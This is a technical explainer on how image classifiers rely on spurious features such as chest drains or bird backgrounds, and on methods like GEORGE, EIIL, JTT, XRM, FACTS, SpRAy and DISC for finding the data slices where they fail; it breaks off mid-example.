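# Methods for discovering spurious features and the data slices where models fail

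## Spurious features, failing slices and why average accuracy hides them

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones, such as marking a photograph "cat" or "dog", or a chest X-ray "collapsed lung". Developers usually judge it by its average accuracy on data held back from training. A classifier can score very well on average while relying on a feature that merely tends to accompany the label, and it then fails on examples where that feature is missing or misleading. Often nobody has recorded which examples those are, so researchers have built methods that search for the misleading feature, or for the failing examples, without labels for either.

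### The chest drain

The best-known case comes from radiology. In a pneumothorax, air gets between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain in the picture. He then marked each pneumothorax in the test set as "drain" or "no drain", and the team scored the network on the two sets separately.

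Their measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen positive film higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on the cases with drains and 0.77 on the cases without. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly describes patients whose collapsed lung a doctor had already found and treated. It hides the network's weaker performance on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis because their condition can kill, whereas a treated pneumothorax is usually benign.

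The gap alone doesn't prove that the network uses the drain. The films with drains also had better labels, and a collapse bad enough to need a drain may be easier to see. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) partly settled this in *Slicing Through Bias*. They trained networks on the same collection and on a second one, CheXpert, and found that confidence in "pneumothorax" was higher when a drain was present, even on films labelled as having no pneumothorax. An easy-to-see collapse can't explain that. The drain also accounted for most of a puzzling difference in performance between men and women. Among CheXpert patients without a pneumothorax, 23.0% of the men and 14.7% of the women had a drain, and the performance difference was no longer significant once the researchers equalised drains between the sexes in the test set.

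The 80% figure for drains is less certain than it looks. In the annotations that Olesen and colleagues used for CXR14, drains appear in only 49.5% of the men with a pneumothorax and 42.8% of the women. They note the discrepancy, and their labels came partly from non-experts and covered a different sample. The shortcut looks real, but how much it affects average accuracy depends on who labelled which films.

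Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for the presence of unlabelled subsets in the data on which performance differs. Checking accuracy by age, sex or scanner helps only when the relevant attribute has been recorded, a limit that *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) still finds in standard medical practice. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that performance also collapses on particular diagnostic findings in newer models that take both images and text.

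### Spurious features and error slices

A *spurious feature* is one that correlates with the label in the training data without being causally related to it, so that the correlation can fail elsewhere. Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *Discover and Cure*, give a homely example: if most cat photographs come from bedrooms, "bed" predicts "cat", though no bed ever made an animal a cat. (The drain fits the definition a little awkwardly, because a collapsed lung does lead to a drain, by way of a doctor. But the drain is no part of the disease, and the correlation disappears in anyone whom the doctor hasn't reached.)

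Causation is hard to determine from a set of images, so Wu and colleagues also adopt a working definition, under which a feature is spurious if it is correlated with the label in some environments but not in others. An *environment* is a subset of the data in which the relation between features and label may differ from that in other subsets. Indoor and outdoor photographs of pets could serve as two environments, with "bed" a useful clue to "cat" only in the first. In this field, a *concept* is a property a person can name, such as "bed" or "stripes", which an image may or may not show. A network can also rely on patterns that nobody has named.

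A *slice* is a set of examples that share a characteristic, such as the vintage vehicles among photographs of cars. It is an *error slice* if the model performs markedly worse on it than on the rest of the data. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, write this as an inequality. With S = 1 for examples in the slice and S = 0 for the others,

average accuracy where S = 1 < average accuracy where S = 0, minus ε

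where ε is a margin that depends on the application. They set it at 10 percentage points for the networks they trained. They also require the slice to be coherent, that is, to match something a person would recognise. Without that requirement the problem would be trivial: the set of all misclassified images satisfies the inequality perfectly and teaches nobody anything.

In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues trained a network to detect neckties in celebrity portraits chosen so that neckties and eyeglasses were correlated. The network was right for 99.1% of people without neckties, but its reported accuracy for those who also wore glasses was only 51.9%. The accompanying code seems to count wrong answers for this slice, which would make the accuracy 48.1%, but either way the network was wrong about half the time. Since it was wrong for only 0.9%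 of all people without neckties, those with glasses can make up at most about 2% of that group.

### The arithmetic of Waterbirds

The same effect is easiest to follow in a dataset with complete counts. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of places. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the spurious feature. Each combination of label and spurious feature is a *group*, so there are four groups. The last column shows how a classifier would perform if it used only the background.

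| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy of a background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% |

On the training data, the background rule is right for 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of 4,795 images, or 95.0%. It misclassifies all 240 images in the other two groups. On the test set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, it is right for 2,897 of 5,794 images, or 50%. A program that always answered "landbird" would get 77.8% on the test set, so the background rule does worse there than ignoring the image, even though its average accuracy on the training data would satisfy most people.

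*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, and for the background rule it is 0%. The average conceals this because of how it weights the groups, and ordinary training uses the same weights. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) picks the model f that minimises the average loss over the n training examples, where the loss ℓ measures how wrong each prediction is:

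(1/n) × the sum of ℓ(f(x), y) over all training examples (x, y)

The average loss over the dataset weights each group's average loss by the group's share of the data. Landbirds on land have a weight of 73%, while waterbirds on land have a weight of 1.2%. A network that has learned to rely on the background can therefore reduce its average loss very little by learning about the birds.

Real networks do better than the background rule, but their average accuracy still hides a weak group. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, with ERM and measured 97.3% average accuracy on test data but only 60.0% in the worst group. On the training data, the same network scored 100% in every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It had fitted these exceptions without learning anything from them that carried over to new birds, so looking for errors in the training set could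 not have revealed the fault.

The 97.3% figure is accuracy on data with the same mix of groups as the training set. It can't be a plain average over the test images in the table, because with one group at 60%, that average could be at most 95.6%. If the worst group is the smallest one, which seems likely, getting 40% of it wrong lowers average accuracy in the training mix by about half a percentage point.

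### MetaShift, where training has no exceptions

Waterbirds contains 240 images that contradict the background rule, but a second common test, a cat-and-dog task made from *MetaShift*, contains none. *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) took a large photograph collection whose annotators had listed the objects in every image, and sorted it into 12,868 sets by subject and context, such as cats with sinks or cats with fences. Wu and colleagues use the cat-and-dog task, and *HSFM* (2026), a paper on a newer training method, lists the same split.

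| Set | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats with sofas | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Cats with beds | 380 | 0 | 0 |
| Dogs with benches | 145 | 0 | 0 |
| Dogs with bikes | 367 | 0 | 0 |
| Cats with shelves | 0 | 34 | 201 |
| Dogs with shelves | 0 | 47 | 259 |

Based on these tags, the rule "sofa or bed means cat, bench or bike means dog" fits all 1,123 training photographs. In the test photographs, both animals appear with shelves, so the rule gives no prediction. A network that had learned the slightly broader rule that household furniture means cat would label all 460 test animals as cats. Its accuracy would be 43.7%, and it would misclassify every dog.

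Something close to this happened in Liang and Zou's own version of the task, which tests only on dogs with shelves (129 images). They kept the same training images of cats with sofas and beds, but used training images of dogs in contexts progressively less similar to shelves. The accuracy of an ERM model fell from 84.4% to 24.0%, well below the 50% or so expected from guessing. The model was labelling most of the dogs as cats, as one would expect if it relied on the indoor background.

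### Three reasons for a failing slice

Failing slices can have causes other than spurious features. Eyuboglu and colleagues use a survey of published failures to distinguish three causes: rare subclasses, correlations and noisy labels.

A *rare* subclass contributes so little to the training loss that the model may never learn it. The survey's examples include speech recognisers that do worse for African American speakers, who were scarce in the training recordings. Another is a hip-fracture detector that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, which caught 98.1% of all fractures but 91.1% of the less common cervical ones.

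*Correlation* slices are the ones that involve spurious features. If a variable C correlates with the label Y, the error slice is the set of examples where the two disagree, such as collapsed lungs without a drain and healthy lungs with one. Melanoma detectors can similarly rely on the violet ink dermatologists use to mark suspicious spots, and then do worse on unmarked melanomas.

*Noisy labels* can lower a model's performance on a slice when annotators make more mistakes there than elsewhere, as people might when labelling another country's street signs. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a likely case in a set of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". Only 60% of the X-rays showing degenerative joint disease were correctly labelled "abnormal", and the AUC on them was 0.76, compared with 0.91 overall.

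The categories can overlap in practice. Waterbirds on land contradict a correlation but are also rare, and both may contribute to the 60% in the worst group. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues add another category, features that are hard to see. Rarity alone doesn't guarantee poor performance on a slice. In the limb X-rays, metal hardware was much less common than joint disease, yet the model detected it almost perfectly (0.98). The remedy depends on the cause. More films of a rare fracture should help the model detect it, but more chest films from the same hospitals, with the same drains in them, would not remove the shortcut.

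### Two ways to search

One strategy starts from the feature. If "bed" only happens to accompany "cat", the strength of the link should vary across the training data, while the shape of a cat should indicate "cat" everywhere. DISC, the method of Wu and colleagues, therefore divides the data into environments and looks for concepts whose link to the label is unstable. The other strategy starts from the errors. Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, looks for regions of held-out data where the model goes wrong, then identifies what the examples there have in common.

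Both methods use *embeddings*, the vectors by which a network represents its inputs, to determine which images are alike. Two photographs of ducks on lakes should have embeddings that are close together. Both methods then group the embeddings with a *Gaussian mixture model*, which treats the data as drawn from several bell-shaped clusters and gives each point a probability of belonging to each cluster. A photograph of a duck on a muddy shore might belong to a cluster of water scenes with probability 0.7 and to a cluster of land scenes with probability 0.3.

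Simpler clustering algorithms can also work. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran k-means on the chest-film network's embeddings of the pneumothorax cases and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster. On the limb X-rays, the same procedure found almost no difference in metal hardware (29% against 26%). *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* points out that training pushes a network to discard variation that doesn't help with its task. Clustering the network's embeddings can't recover that variation, which may explain such failures.

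The two strategies also need different data. A search for unstable features needs the feature to vary. In the MetaShift task, beds appear with 380 of the 611 training cats. Wu and colleagues note that if beds appeared with all of them, there would be no way to distinguish beds from cats using the data. A search for errors needs examples that the model gets wrong. Held-out photographs of cats on beds and dogs beside bikes would supply very few, even if the model relied heavily on the beds and bikes.

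## Ways of partitioning training data when the groups are unknown

DISC needs environments to find unstable concepts, but most datasets provide only a class label for each image. If a dataset also recorded the background of every bird, a developer could use *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), which trains a model to minimise the loss of the group with the highest loss instead of the average loss. Without such records, the developer has to infer the groups from the data.

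Nearly all methods for partitioning training data when the groups are unknown first train a network, then divide the examples using information from it, such as its embeddings, losses, mistakes or the pixels its predictions rely on.

### Clustering each class: GEORGE

A network's prediction depends only on the embedding it computes. If waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water had the same distribution of embeddings, the network would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore implies that the two distributions don't fully overlap, and a larger gap implies less overlap. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) bases its method, GEORGE, on this argument.

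One method trains a network with ERM, takes the activations of its second-to-last layer as embeddings, and compresses these to one or two dimensions. It can do this with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points together as it discards dimensions. Alternatively, it can keep only the embedding's position along the direction that crosses the decision boundary, which shows how far an image lies on the right or wrong side of that boundary. The method then clusters each class separately, usually with a Gaussian mixture model, because clustering all the birds together would probably just separate landbirds from waterbirds, which the labels already do.

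To choose the number of clusters, Sohoni and colleagues use the *Silhouette score*. For any point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster, and b its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The formula, as in scikit-learn's *silhouette_score*, a standard software implementation, is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

A point at an average distance of 2 from its own cluster and 8 from the nearest other cluster scores (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. A point midway between two clusters scores about 0, and a point closer to a neighbouring cluster than to its own scores below 0. GEORGE tries every number of clusters from 2 to 10 for each class and keeps the number with the highest average score.

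Small clusters still tended to be absorbed into large ones, which is a problem because a rare failing group is likely to form a small cluster. Sohoni and colleagues therefore split each cluster into five and keep a piece as a separate cluster if it has enough points and those points score better than before. They skip this step when the embedding is a single number. Too many clusters can also reduce accuracy. In a task that separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with very few 8s in the training data, they set the number of clusters by hand and then trained a new network with group DRO. Its accuracy on the worst digit was 95.0% with 2 clusters per class, 96.3% with 5 and 90.8% with 100.

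The Silhouette score is higher for tight, well-separated clusters, whether or not the network fails on them. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the rare failing subclass is blond men. When the clusters were built from the trained network's own embeddings, blond men made up about 14% of the cluster that best matched them. With embeddings from BiT, a network pretrained on a very large image collection, they made up 93%. But the BiT clusters had a lower Silhouette score, so the automatic rule would have rejected them.

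The method can also fail if the embeddings don't separate the subclasses well. On the digits, a simple convolutional network separated them well, but a plain fully connected network separated them much less. Sohoni and colleagues found that GEORGE still worked with some wrong labels, as long as a class contained fewer of them than its smallest subclass had members. In Waterbirds, that means fewer than 56 wrong labels among the waterbirds.

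On Waterbirds, the single-number embedding worked better than UMAP. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that using it amounts to picking out the images that the network got wrong or nearly wrong. One cluster captured 91% of the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set, but they made up only 19% of the cluster, or about 51 of roughly 270 images. For landbirds on water, the figures were 93% and 33%.

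### Environments that break invariance: EIIL

In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) partition the data by running an existing training method, *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), in reverse. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced IRM in 2019 for data already divided into environments. It assumes that a reliable feature has the same relation to the label in every environment. If two images have the same embedding, they should be equally likely to show a waterbird, whichever environment they come from. An embedding that records only the background violates this if the link between birds and backgrounds differs between environments.

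In its practical form, IRM trains a model f to minimise

the sum over environments e of [ R_e(f) + λ × | dR_e(w·f)/dw | at w = 1 ]

Here R_e is the average loss in environment e, and λ sets the weight of the second term, the invariance penalty. The number w multiplies the model's output scores. It stays at 1, and the derivative measures whether the loss in that environment would fall if all the scores were a little larger or smaller. A penalty of zero means that no such rescaling would help in any environment. (With more than two classes, the penalty uses the length of a gradient instead of a single derivative.)

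IRM holds the environments fixed and changes the model to make the penalty small. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) first holds a trained model fixed and changes the environments to make the penalty large. Each example i gets a probability q_i(e) of belonging to environment e, and these probabilities act as weights on the losses:

R̃_e(f, q) = (1/n) × the sum of q_i(e) × ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) over all n training examples

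EIIL then chooses q to maximise

the sum over e = 1, 2 of | dR̃_e(w·f, q)/dw | at w = 1

These "soft" assignments can change gradually, so gradient steps can improve them from a random start. At the end, the algorithm samples one environment for each example from its probabilities, and an invariant learner uses these environments to train a new model.

An example shows why this can find the shortcut. Suppose a network uses only the background of a Waterbirds image and always predicts the matching bird with 95% confidence. With cross-entropy loss, the derivative is about −0.15 for each of the 4,555 images where bird and background match, because more confidence would reduce the loss there, and about +2.80 for each of the 240 where they conflict. These contributions cancel almost exactly over the whole training set, and they still cancel within each half if the set is split at random. Putting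 all the matching images in one environment and all the conflicting ones in the other makes the derivatives −0.14 and +0.14, and the sum of their sizes reaches its maximum of 0.28.

When Creager and colleagues ran EIIL on Waterbirds, most landbirds on water and waterbirds on land ended up in the same environment. The inference worked better with a network that had not finished training. They suspect that networks rely on easy features such as background colour early in training.

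A quicker rule for large datasets sorts the examples into bins by the model's confidence. Within each bin, it puts the examples with one label in one environment and those with the other label in the other. The rule doesn't specify which label goes in which environment. If waterbirds go to environment 1 in every bin, the environments repeat the class labels. If the assignment depends on the model's prediction, the environments separate its errors from its correct answers. On a collection of 269,038 online comments, the rule produced the second kind of split.

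EIIL depends heavily on the fixed model relying on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues tested this on coloured digits, labelled by whether the digit was below 5. They flipped 25% of the labels at random, so shape agreed with the label 75% of the time. Colour predicted the label better in training, agreeing with it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, but it agreed only 10% of the time in the test data. An ERM model learned colour and scored 13.8% on the test, while EIIL followed by IRM scored 68.4%. IRM with the original environments scored 65.5%, perhaps because those environments differed only slightly in how well colour predicted the label.

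The researchers then reduced the number of flipped labels. When fewer than 10% were flipped, shape predicted the label better than colour did, so the ERM model learned shape and EIIL failed. Its environments now differed in how well shape predicted the label, so the next model would learn to ignore the feature it needed. EIIL worked at every noise level when the researchers used a fixed model that they had written to use colour alone.

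### Mistakes as the minority group: Just Train Twice and XRM

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues proposed in 2021, reaches a similar partition without searching over environments. It trains an ERM model for a limited number of passes through the data and collects the training examples that the model gets wrong, which stand in for the minority group. It then trains a second model with extra weight on those examples in the loss.

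On Waterbirds, a first model that relied entirely on the background would misclassify exactly the 240 conflicting images. It is hard to know when to stop training this model, because too little training leaves it misclassifying many birds on their usual backgrounds as well, while too much lets it fit the exceptions, so few mistakes remain. Developers usually choose the stopping point using validation images with group labels, although the method is meant for cases where the groups are unknown. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) reports that JTT reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with such validation labels and 71.2% without them. On CelebA, it fell from 81.1% to 48.3%.

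Pezeshki and colleagues designed cross-risk minimisation (XRM) to avoid this dependence. They randomly assign each training example to one of two networks, the twins. Each twin trains only on its own half, so memorisation can't hide its mistakes on the other half.

Held-out mistakes alone would still give a blurred partition. An ordinary network gets about 60% of Waterbirds' worst group right, so many exceptions would land among the typical examples. XRM therefore makes the twins worse on purpose. At each training step, it can replace an example's label with the prediction of the twin that isn't training on it, with probability

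(p − 1/K) × K/(K − 1)

where p is that twin's confidence and K is the number of classes. With two classes this is 2p − 1. If the twin calls a waterbird on land a "landbird" with 95% confidence, the label changes with probability 0.9, and at 60% confidence with probability 0.2. The other twin then trains on "landbird" for that image, which strengthens its own reliance on the background. Pezeshki and colleagues call the effect an echo chamber.

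The method chooses settings such as the learning rate without group labels, by selecting the pair of twins with the most changed labels at the end of training. It then restores the original labels and puts an example in the "mistake" environment if either twin gets it wrong. The same rule works for validation images, which neither twin has trained on. On Waterbirds, the label changes occurred almost entirely in the two smallest groups. The method needed both the label changes and the training of the twins on separate halves of the data.

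XRM assumes that whatever the twins learn quickly and confidently is spurious, but this can be false. Pezeshki and colleagues built two versions of the coloured digits with indistinguishable pooled training data. In both, shape agreed with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. In one version shape remained reliable at test time, and a model trained by group DRO on XRM's environments scored 71%, against 37% for ERM. In the other version colour remained reliable, and using XRM's environments lowered accuracy from 85% to 57%. This is an instance of the general result that pooled data can't always determine the right environments.

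A mislabelled example can also look just like an exception. XRM's mistakes may include a waterbird on land, a landbird labelled "waterbird", and a hard-to-see bird on its usual background. CrossSplit (Kim et al., 2023) uses confident held-out mistakes in a similar way to deal with mislabelled data.

### Strengthening the shortcut first: FACTS

Memorisation is a problem for any method that examines a fully trained network on its own training data. Modern networks are usually *overparameterised*, meaning they have more adjustable weights than they need to fit every training example. Such a network can memorise the exceptions individually, as the one that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds did, and the exceptions then can't be found by looking at its training mistakes.

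*FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues) measured this on NICO++95, a set of photographs of six kinds of object, each shown mostly in one context, such as birds on grass. After ordinary training, accuracy differed by 0.1 percentage points between the training photographs that followed the pattern and those that broke it.

Their method, First Amplify Correlations and Then Slice (FACTS), removes the network's capacity to store exceptions. It trains with heavy *weight decay*, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights:

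average loss + λ × the sum of the squared weights

A large λ prevents the network from learning the large, specialised weights needed to fit individual exceptions. The network instead learns a simple rule that fits most of the data, such as the shortcut. Training draws equally from each class, because otherwise the network might always predict the largest class. On NICO++95, the accuracy gap on the training photographs rose to 23 percentage points.

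FACTS chooses the weight decay λ without group labels. For each candidate value, Yenamandra and colleagues take the network at its peak training accuracy and record the probability it gives to each example's correct label. They choose the λ for which these probabilities vary most within each class. If a network relies on the shortcut, the typical birds should get high probabilities and the exceptions low ones, which makes the variance large. On NICO++95, the variance peaked at a weight decay of 1.0, where it was about twice as large as at any other setting tried. That setting also gave the best ranking of the exceptions.

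Amplifying the network improved the ranking modestly. Yenamandra and colleagues scored the ranking by average precision, which is 1 when every exception comes before every typical example. The amplified network scored 0.31, compared with 0.14 for an ordinary network and 0.06 for a random order.

A low probability can identify an exception but not which exceptions belong together. For example, a bird over water and a bird at sunset may both break the grass rule. In its second stage, FACTS therefore fits a Gaussian mixture model to the held-out images of each class. The model combines the amplified network's output scores with embeddings from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The output scores separate exceptions from typical images, and the CLIP embeddings keep images with similar content together. FACTS forms 36 slices per class and shows people the leading images from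 the slices with the lowest accuracy. Among the birds, accuracy was lowest on a slice of birds by water (21%) and a slice of birds at sunset (22%), and it was 100% on a slice of birds on grass.

The approach works only if the shortcut is easier to learn than the real task and dominates the data. Yenamandra and colleagues also assume that no image contains more than one spurious feature, and they don't try to find failures caused by mislabelled or ambiguous examples. For Waterbirds, the earlier method GEORGE also restrained the network first, using a weight decay of 1.0 (10,000 times the ordinary setting) because this pushed the images further apart along the direction that crosses the decision boundary.

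### Clustering explanations: SpRAy

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), introduced by Lapuschkin and colleagues in 2019, instead clusters explanations of the network's predictions. The explanation for one image is an *attribution map*, which gives every pixel a number for how much it contributed to the prediction and is usually viewed as a heatmap. SpRAy computes these maps with layerwise relevance propagation, which traces the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels.

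SpRAy clusters such maps from a large number of images, so that images with similar explanations are grouped together even if they look quite different. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe each cluster as a decision strategy. In a classic discovery from this line of work, a network recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Its heatmaps for tagged photographs would have a hot spot in the same corner, while those for untagged photographs would highlight something else.

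In Waterbirds, if a network relied on the background, its heatmaps would highlight the background in every image, so their location alone would do little to separate the groups. The sign of the contributions could help, because in images of waterbirds, a water background would count towards "waterbird" and a land background would count against it. Clustering each class separately by these signed maps could ideally recover all four groups.

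Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy has difficulty with complex features and with severe imbalance between groups. Complex features are probably harder because they vary more. A lake can have any shape and appear anywhere around the bird, whereas a copyright tag always covers the same few pixels. A group with very few images may yield too few heatmaps to form a cluster. If the network has memorised the exceptions, it may also recognise each one by a different accidental detail, so their heatmaps would not resemble each other.

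### The ideal partition of Waterbirds

If each method worked perfectly, it would divide the birds as follows. The counts are for the training set, though FACTS forms its final slices in held-out data.

| Method | Signal | Ideal partition |
|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | Position in the embedding space | Landbirds: 3,498 and 184; waterbirds: 1,057 and 56 |
| EIIL | Violation of invariance by a fixed model | 4,555 matching and 240 conflicting images |
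| JTT | Training errors of an early-stopped model | 4,555 correct and 240 wrong |
| XRM | Mistakes by either twin | 4,555 without a mistake and 240 with one |
| FACTS | Output scores of an amplified model, plus image content | The same four groups as GEORGE |
| SpRAy | Similarity of attribution maps | The same four groups, if it runs on each class separately |

The two-way partitions contain the same information as the four-way ones because a developer can cross them with the class labels, as Pezeshki and colleagues do before training with group DRO. In the cat-and-dog task from MetaShift, however, an ideal two-way split would put all 1,123 training photographs on one side, since none of them contradicts the furniture rule.

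Even a perfect partition doesn't identify the spurious feature. The 240 conflicting Waterbirds images all have a mismatch between bird and background, but 184 show water and 56 show land. EIIL, JTT and XRM output only a list of image numbers, and GEORGE outputs numbered clusters. FACTS and SpRAy provide more information, in the form of similar images or heatmaps, but a heatmap that highlights a lake doesn't show whether the network responds to the colour, the ripples or the shoreline.

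A person or another program then has to compare the two sets and describe how they differ. Pezeshki and colleagues did this by eye when they ran XRM on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with no group labels. The planes that the twins classified correctly tended to have blue sky behind them, and the deer tended to stand in green landscapes, while the misclassified ones were less typical. They concluded that background colour was the spurious feature. The partition fits that explanation, but it would also fit any other property that differs between the two sets, such as camera angle.

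## Scoring concepts by how unstable they are across environments

Once a method has partitioned the training data, someone still has to work out what distinguishes the parts. DISC (Discover and Cure) does this with a list of named concepts. It measures how strongly each concept pulls the network towards a class in each environment, and treats the concept as probably spurious if the pull differs a lot between environments. The variance of this pull across environments is called *concept sensitivity*. As the network trains, DISC alternates between finding spurious concepts and using these scores to change the training images to correct for them.

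### The premise

DISC relies on an observation by Wu and colleagues that a spurious concept tends to appear in some subsets of a class and not in others, and that its correlation with the label also differs between subsets. For example, a network trained only on indoor photographs of cats would probably learn to use "bed" as a clue, while one trained only on outdoor photographs would not.

In their presentation slides, Wu and colleagues motivate the correction with a second idea, that a network learns a spurious feature because the feature is unevenly distributed across the classes. If beds often appear with cats but rarely with dogs, showing the network dogs with beds should weaken the link between beds and cats.

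The observation does not always hold. Although whiskers are part of a cat, they show up in close-ups but not in distant photographs, so their link to "cat" could vary too. A high concept sensitivity is therefore evidence that a concept is spurious, as Wu and colleagues also describe it, but a person still has to judge whether the concept belongs to the class.

### The concept bank

The list of candidates, or *concept bank*, contains 224 concepts in six categories: colour, texture, nature, city, household and others. They include "redness", "polka dots", "lake", "bench", "sofa" and "beak". Wu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from text, to generate 200 images for each concept (44,800 in total), with the concept's name or its plural as the prompt. Users can extend the bank by adding a name to the list and running the generator again.

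Generated images can have an advantage over photographs. In BRODEN, an older collection of images labelled with visual concepts, Wu and colleagues found that pictures of trees very often included people, such as hikers. A program that learned "tree" from those pictures might partly learn "person". The generated pictures of trees were much less likely to include people. However, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the generator has its own biases. Some of the names in the concept bank, such as "base", "board" and "back", also make vague prompts.

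### Concept activation vectors

DISC uses *concept activation vectors* (CAVs) to connect these images to what the network computes. Been Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). A CAV is the direction in a network's embedding space that separates images with a concept from images without it. The concept need not be one of the network's classes, and a user can choose it after training by supplying example images.

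For "bed", DISC computes the network's embeddings of 150 bed images and of 150 images drawn at random from the other concepts. It then trains a linear support vector machine, which places a flat boundary between the two sets of embeddings with as wide a margin as it can. The CAV, v, is the vector perpendicular to this boundary that points towards the bed images. For an image x with embedding g(x), the product v · g(x) gives the image's position along the "bed" direction and should be higher if the image shows a bed.

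Kim and colleagues used CAVs in a test called TCAV. It measures the share of a class's images for which moving the embedding slightly along the CAV would raise the network's score for that class. A result of 0.9 for "stripes" and "zebra" would mean that moving the embedding slightly toward "stripes" would raise the zebra score for 90% of the zebra images.

TCAV can't detect instability at the layer that DISC uses. Only one linear layer comes after the embedding, so a step along the CAV changes the zebra score by the same amount for every image. TCAV would therefore give the same result, either 0 or 1, in every environment. DISC instead uses a quantity derived from the training loss, which depends on the data in each environment.

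A concept's CAV also varies with the images used to compute it. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) found that a CAV's variance falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random images used for comparison. They also cite work by Ramaswamy and colleagues from 2023 in which CAVs for the same concept pointed in quite different directions when computed from different image collections. This matters for DISC because it learns its directions from generated pictures and applies them to photographs.

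*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson et al., 2024) identifies further problems with CAVs. A CAV can be inconsistent between layers, entangled with the CAVs of related concepts, and dependent on where in the image the concept appears. DISC avoids the first problem by using a single layer. It is more exposed to entanglement, because most of the random comparison images for "tree" look nothing like a tree, and greenness alone might distinguish many of them from the tree images. Wu and colleagues suggest using harder comparisons, such as grass and flowers, but their experiments used random ones.

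### Clusters and environments

DISC uses two networks. The first is an ordinary ERM network, which DISC uses only to cluster the training images. DISC fits a separate Gaussian mixture model for each class, using this network's embedding and prediction for each image. Including the prediction can put the network's errors in different clusters from its correct answers. Including it helps less if the network has memorised the training data, because the network then predicts each image's training label with high confidence.

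DISC clusters the data once, dividing each class into k clusters numbered 1 to k. It forms environment 1 from all the clusters numbered 1, environment 2 from those numbered 2, and so on, so that every environment contains every label. The numbers are arbitrary, so DISC reshuffles them in each epoch, or pass through the training data, to keep the results from depending on which cat cluster is grouped with which dog cluster.

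This helps in the cat-and-dog task from MetaShift, whose training photographs contain no exceptions. Clustering within classes can still separate the cats with sofas from those with beds, and the dogs with benches from those with bikes. Wu and colleagues' plots for this task show clusters that match these sets well. Two clusters per class can be joined into two environments in only two ways. The sofa cats go with either the bench dogs or the bike dogs, and the bed cats go with the other dogs. Either way, most of the beds end up in one environment, so "bed" varies between environments, while an indoor wall behind both sets of cats would not.

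On Waterbirds the clusters captured only part of the difference in backgrounds. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the extremely uneven groups.

### How strongly a concept pulls towards a class

The second network is the one that DISC trains and corrects. Its last layer, ω, has one row of weights for each class, and a class's score is essentially the product of its row with the embedding. For each environment G_j, DISC computes the *environment gradient matrix*

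M_j = the gradient, with respect to ω, of the average loss over G_j

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, so −M_j shows how the last layer would change if the network trained on environment j alone. To save time, DISC estimates M_j from a small random batch.

DISC then multiplies the matrix by the concept's CAV. The result is one number per class, which Wu and colleagues call the *concept tendency score*. If training on an environment would turn the "cat" weights towards the "bed" direction, "bed" has a high tendency score for "cat" in that environment. For cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, the score for concept i and class y can be written as

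the average over G_j of (t − p) × (v_i · g(x))

where t is 1 if the image's label is y and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability that the network gives to y. The first factor is the amount by which the network underrates the class on that image. The second is the image's position along the concept direction. The score is therefore high when the network underrates "cat" on the images that show beds.

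An invented example gives some numbers. Take three environments, each with as many cats as dogs, and a network at the start of training that gives every image a probability of 0.5 for "cat". Suppose that only cats appear with beds, and that v · g(x) is 4 for an image with a bed and 0 for one without. In environment 1, 90% of the cats are on beds. Cats are half of the images, so the tendency of "bed" towards "cat" is

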